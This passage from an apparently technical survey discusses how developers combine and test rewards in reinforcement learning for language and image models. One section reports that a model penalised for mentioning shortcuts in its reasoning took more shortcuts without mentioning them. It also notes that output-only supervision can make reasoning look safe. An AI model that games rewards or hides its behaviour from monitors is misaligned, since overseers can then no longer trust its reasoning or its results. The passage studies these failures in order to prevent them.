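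To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as free of such faults. Eight existing scorers chose the faultless image 39% to 68% of the time, counting a tie as half, where guessing would give 50%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. It checks whether a tennis racket, for example, is present, so a bent one can pass. HPS may also score the same picture highly for its colours, so adding the two rewards together does not penalise the bent racket.

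Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for these faults by automatically tuning the instructions given to a vision-language model. It reached 80% on the pairs. Adding it to the combination of HPS and the object detector raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52. The earlier aesthetic gains may have come partly from the exaggerated colours.

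### Penalties on written reasoning

A reward can also be wrong about behaviour because it scores only what the model writes about that behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

Over the run, the model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The model's behaviour therefore seems to have got worse even though its reasoning looked better.

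Suppose a model attempts a coding task four times. Each attempt gains 1 point if its solution passes the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Rollout | Test reward | Penalty | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails (each of two) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.5 |

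Training favours only the silent shortcut. If the model eventually takes it every time, the average test reward rises from 0.5 to 1 and the average penalty falls to zero. Both rewards are then as high as they can be, even though the model takes shortcuts twice as often as before.

Google's figures also show that the amount of language about shortcuts was a poor measure of how many the model took. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of that number, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It didn't mention about 46 of those 126, compared with 11 of the original 100, so the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. That is a drop of 10%, while language about shortcuts fell by 61%. The model may have described its shortcuts more briefly, or written less about shortcuts that it considered and rejected.

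In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The published comparison doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since ordinary training on the task reward can increase shortcuts too. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

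Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully prevent it from becoming misleading. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) reports that training a model only to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe when its behaviour isn't.

### Keeping one measure out of training

A developer can't detect a shared bias from the training scores, so they need at least one measure that has different failure modes and plays no part in training. In the shared-bias model, if the developer trains on the average of five scorers and holds out a sixth of the same kind, the sixth score rises 91% as much as the training score, which appears to confirm the gain. A measure on the same scale that contains quality and noise but not the shared bias rises only 45% as much. In the rare-exploit example, the sixth scorer would also reach 5.14 at full strength,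 while the independent measure would fall to −0.57.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw a version of this when they evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data. The evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than the one with the reward model.

The held-out measure can be useful even if it is noisy, because independent noise averages out over many prompts. Detecting a large drop may take only a few hundred examples, but ruling out a small bias takes far more. Afrin and Shihab derived a formal upper limit on the error that a search could exploit, but with only 80 pairs of responses the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

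For maths, the measure can be a set of problems with known answers, which is how Rentschler and Roberts noticed the collapse. That would still miss flawed reasoning behind correct answers, so a developer who cares about the reasoning needs to check it too. In Google's run, signs in the solutions revealed what was hidden by the wording of the reasoning. For images, a developer can use pairs like those of Hong and colleagues to test in advance whether a proposed measure would detect a particular fault.

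People may also need to look at the outputs, because an overall score can rise even when the model has a serious fault. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that an image model trained on preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards reached a win rate of 64.2%, with Gemini as the judge. An inspection of 205 of its failures found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled or unrequested text, and it replaced requested styles such as painting with cinematic photorealism. The developers then added a reward to discourage both, and the final model's win rate was 66.0%.

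Once a measure becomes a reward, the model can learn to exploit it too, so the developer needs another check. Choosing among many training runs by a held-out score has a similar but weaker effect, because it favours runs that happen to exploit that score's errors. For the same reason, a developer who shows the evaluator some known answers, which stabilised Rentschler and Roberts's training, should test accuracy on other problems.

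## How practitioners decide which rewards to combine

Technical reports on recent models usually list the rewards developers combined, but give few weights and even fewer tests of whether each reward was needed. DeepSeek-AI describes its recipes in *DeepSeek-R1*, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *JoyAI-Image* covers an image generator. In *Uni-Synergy*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about a particular person, pet or object and to draw pictures of it. The table summarises these accounts.

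| Model | Rewards | Weights or gates | Published test of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Correctness, format, language consistency; learned models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts | Correctness and format weighted equally | Language consistency, on a smaller model |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Correctness, length penalty and language consistency for reasoning and agent tasks; rubric scores for general tasks | Not given | A variant with a weaker length penalty and different training data |
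| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules or tests for tasks that are easy to check, rubric scores for others; a separate length penalty for each reasoning mode | Not given | None |
| *JoyAI-Image* | Aesthetic score and text-image match | Not given | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Understanding, prompt match, likeness, facial likeness | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 for objects and animals; 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for people | Four combinations |

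### The reasons developers give

JoyAI-Image calls its two scorers "complementary" and says that using both improves visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt. That is plausible, since an aesthetic scorer ignores the prompt. But the paper includes no run with only one of the scorers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

DeepSeek-AI says it used a length penalty in DeepSeek-V3.2 because long reasoning makes a model slow and expensive to run. The company also trained an experimental variant, Speciale, with a weaker penalty.

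| Benchmark | V3.2 score | V3.2 tokens | Speciale score | Speciale tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 93.1% | 16,000 | 96.0% | 23,000 |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 92.5% | 19,000 | 99.2% | 27,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (maths) | 78.3% | 27,000 | 84.5% | 45,000 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 83.3% | 16,000 | 88.7% | 27,000 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4% | 7,000 | 85.7% | 16,000 |

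Speciale scored higher on these and on the other three benchmarks in the comparison, and used 39% to 129% more tokens. The gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because Speciale also trained only on reasoning problems and used extra data and a different reward method for mathematical proofs.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives no reason for its language-consistency reward, though DeepSeek-AI had earlier justified it by readability. The report also describes a second way to keep the language consistent, in which the model samples only from its more likely tokens when generating rollouts and training applies the same restriction. DeepSeek-AI found that this preserved language consistency but doesn't report whether the reward was still necessary.

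DeepSeek used rule-based scoring wherever possible in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) because rules resist manipulation. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on correctness and format, it left out neural reward models because they may invite reward hacking in large-scale training, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* also shows a training run in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming contests fell.

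For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI stopped using reward models that output a single learned score. Instead, the policy judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning also trains it to judge. The company reports that this gives robust scores with few human annotations. A model that judges itself may still miss its own mistakes, as happened in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, though the judge there had no such training.

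*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes training models for agent tasks with a router that sends each rollout to rule-based checks, rubric scoring or both. If a rule fails to run, a language model judges the response instead. The developers convert every score to 0 or 1, but the rewards can still differ in influence because some vary more than others. A reward that half the rollouts earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.14 for one that 2% earn.

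DeepSeek-V4's training also separates rewards that belong to different tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's training had ended with one stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation together. For V4, the company replaced that stage with distillation from more than ten specialist models, each trained with rewards for its own domain. The student writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities by minimising

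$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is a specialist and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. If all the specialists taught the same prompt and their weights added up to 1, the best possible student would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

PRISM trains a policy for each reward and combines the positive policies in a similar product, so specialists with conflicting rewards would still produce a compromise. The method avoids this to the extent that each prompt has one relevant specialist, such as the maths specialist for a maths problem. DeepSeek-AI writes that distillation largely avoids the losses common in mixed training, but gives no direct comparison.

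Each specialist still has conflicts between rewards for the same response. DeepSeek-AI handles the conflict between accuracy and length by offering three reasoning modes, each trained with its own length penalty, so users can choose how much the model reasons.

### Testing what each reward adds

An ablation measures the effect of a reward by comparing training with and without it. An add-one ablation adds one reward to a small starting set, while a leave-one-out ablation removes one from the full set. The two can give different results. Suppose a model reaches 50% accuracy when trained with a correctness reward alone, 54% when either of two extra rewards is added, and 54% with all three. Adding either extra reward to the correctness reward raises accuracy by 4 points, but removing either one from the full set has no effect. A developer who relied on the leave-one-out test and dropped both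 would lose 4 points.

Shen and colleagues trained their model with four combinations of rewards. One reward measures understanding by comparing the facts the model infers with the correct ones. The other three score the picture for its match to the prompt, its likeness to a reference photo and the likeness of the face. The researchers used seven scores to evaluate understanding and eight to evaluate generation.

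| Reward added | Rewards already present | Understanding scores that rose | Generation scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Understanding, prompt match | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 | Detailed reasoning (−0.003), text questions (−0.013), match to detailed prompts (−0.002), likeness on detailed prompts that need reasoning (−0.002) |
| Prompt match | Understanding, likeness | 5 of 7 | 8 of 8 | Wording of answers about pictures (−0.008), text questions (−0.008) |
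| Facial likeness | Understanding, prompt match, likeness | 6 of 7 | 8 of 8 | Wording of inferred facts (−0.002) |

The full set of rewards gave the best result on 13 of the 15 scores. The face reward brought the most consistent gains, including 0.022 for matching detailed prompts that require reasoning and 0.017 for likeness in simple pictures. It also raised one score for answering text questions by 0.021. Shen and colleagues believe generation rewards can improve understanding because the model reasons about the subject before drawing it. Chance is another possible explanation, since they report only one result per combination.

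A quality sometimes improves more with a reward that measures something else. Combining the understanding reward with the prompt-match reward produced better likeness scores than combining it with the likeness reward on three of the four picture tasks, though by no more than 0.006.

The experiment has other limits. No run leaves out the understanding reward, so its contribution is unknown. The weights always add up to 1, so each new reward also takes weight from the others. The training method also uses a provisional score to discard unpromising pictures early, and the paper suggests the prompt-match scorer for this. That scorer may therefore have influenced even the run without a prompt-match reward.

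*TextAlign* (2026) tests three rewards for the text in generated images by removing one at a time. The rewards score the text as a whole, by word, and by character. On the image generator Z-Image, using all three gave the best word precision and recall, but some versions with one reward removed did slightly better on edit distance or exact accuracy. The choice of rewards therefore depends partly on which errors matter most.

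Ablations also need a control run with meaningless rewards. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work like correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. An improvement after adding a reward therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from what the reward measures.

### Fewer rewards or more

Every additional reward needs tuning and gives the model another target to exploit. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, some teams reward only correctness. The survey warns that rewards meant to make responses clear and consistent can encourage reward hacking.

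Tuning the weights quickly becomes expensive. Trying three weights for each secondary reward takes nine runs with two such rewards and 81 with four. Even a leave-one-out test is costly at full scale. The final stage of training DeepSeek-R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, or about $82,000 at DeepSeek-AI's assumed rental price. Repeating it five times, once without each of the five rewards, would cost about $410,000, more than the $294,000 the company reports for the whole project. This may be one reason DeepSeek-AI tested its language reward on a smaller model.

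Weights can also have the opposite of their intended effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained to produce process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow, using separate rewards for syntax, meaning and ease of understanding. When the researchers raised the weight on syntax from a third to 60%, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662. A reward can't conflict with itself, so unstable training is a likelier cause. The researchers suggest that the unequal weights made the total reward less informative. Reweighting failed completely on a Llama model but partly worked on a Qwen model.

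The argument for combining rewards is that each one misses some errors. *ArtChart* (2026) trains an image generator to draw decorative charts. One reward compares the text in the chart with the required labels and values. It gives full marks to a chart whose labels are all spelled correctly but attached to the wrong bars, so the developers added a second reward that checks each label's position.

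*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise gives a reason for each reward it adds to factual accuracy. A preference model is needed to keep the writing from deteriorating because the training has no KL penalty. A format reward separates the reasoning from the answer, and a length penalty discourages redundant text. A developer who can name the error a new reward should prevent can test whether it does. Without a specific error to prevent, the extra tuning and risk are hard to justify.

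### Choosing rewards for a maths model

The experiments so far suggest a procedure for choosing rewards. The example below applies it to an imaginary maths model, and **all the numbers in it are invented**.

**The developer names the goal and the primary reward.** The goal is more correct solutions, with sound reasoning and a reasonable length. Correctness is the primary reward because a program (the verifier) can check it. The verifier accepts only boxed answers. The other candidates are format (1 if the answer is in a box), length (1 if the response stays within 4,000 tokens) and process (the average step score, from 0 to 1). The developer also measures the share of correct solutions whose reasoning an expert judges sound, but doesn't use it in training.

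The model writes eight solutions to each of 200 problems, and the developer applies all four candidate scorers to the 1,600 responses. At this stage, 40% of the responses are correct.

The developer should **compute covariances and conflict ratios** within each problem and then average them across problems. For simplicity, suppose every problem gives the same mix of responses. 40% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones are within the length limit. The average process score is 0.70 for correct solutions and 0.55 for wrong ones.

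| Candidate | Average | Covariance with correctness | Conflict ratio | Ratio expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.96 | +0.016 | 56% | 59% |
| Length | 0.52 | −0.048 | 60% | 50% |
| Process | 0.61 | +0.036 | 36% | 50% |

Length conflicts with correctness, while process scores reinforce correctness. The ratio for format is high only because most wrong answers are also in a box. Practitioners can avoid mistaking this for a conflict by comparing the ratio with chance and checking the covariance.

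The developer trains briefly on each candidate reward separately to capture what the covariances miss, and once on random rewards as a control.

| Trained on | Correct | Boxed | Within limit | Process score | Correct solutions with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 96% | 52% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Random rewards | 41% | 96% | 52% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Correctness | 48% | 99% | 45% | 0.65 | 83% |
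| Format | 41% | 100% | 52% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Length | 33% | 95% | 97% | 0.57 | 74% |
| Process | 43% | 96% | 38% | 0.78 | 75% |

The process run needs a closer look because its own score rose a lot, while accuracy rose only slightly and the reasoning became less sound. The responses also became longer, so the model may be padding its solutions with easy steps, as happened in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

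The developer drops the format reward because it is redundant, but continues to measure format. The model already earns close to the maximum format reward, the correctness reward requires a boxed answer, and training on format did no better than training on random rewards. The format reward would be worth keeping for a model that boxed only 9% of its answers, like the one Du and colleagues started with.

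**Practitioners can gate the secondary rewards on the primary one.** Gating protected accuracy in the GDPO experiments with a length reward. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) does the same for reasoning in specialist fields such as law and medicine, giving a response its reasoning score only if the answer is correct. In the example, rewarding length and process only on correct answers changes the covariance with correctness to +0.096 for length and +0.168 for process.

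The weights should take account of how much each score varies among correct solutions. If the standard deviations there are 0.49 for length and 0.12 for process, weights of 0.1 and 0.4 give the two about the same influence. The reward is then

$$R = C\,(1 + 0.1\,L + 0.4\,P)$$

where $C$, $L$ and $P$ are the scores for correctness, length and process. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one between 1 and 1.5.

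When every answer is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo these small weights, so the developer omits the division, as DeepSeek-AI did in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The next table compares the results with and without the division for a group of four correct solutions.

| Correct solution | Reward | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, process score 0.9 | 1.46 | +1.22 | +0.11 |
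| Long, process score 0.9 | 1.36 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Short, process score 0.6 | 1.34 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Long, process score 0.6 | 1.24 | −1.22 | −0.11 |

Without the division, the last solution gets −0.11. It would get −1.04 if its answer were wrong, so correctness has far more influence than the bonuses.

A developer who cares more about efficiency might want to give it more weight on easy problems. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, lets the efficiency reward dominate when most of the answers in a group are correct and lowers its weight when few are.

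**Test the combination and keep checking it.** The developer trains with the full reward and with each bonus removed in turn, then repeats the measurements during the main run, because the relations between rewards change as the model improves. Suppose that by step 300 the process score of correct solutions has risen from 0.70 to 0.88, while the share with sound reasoning rose to 84% at step 200 and then fell to 79%. The process reward has stopped measuring what it was meant to measure. The developer returns to the model saved at step 200 and continues with

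$$R = C\,(1 + 0.1\,L)$$

The expert check has now influenced the training, so the developer uses new problems and different experts for the final evaluation.
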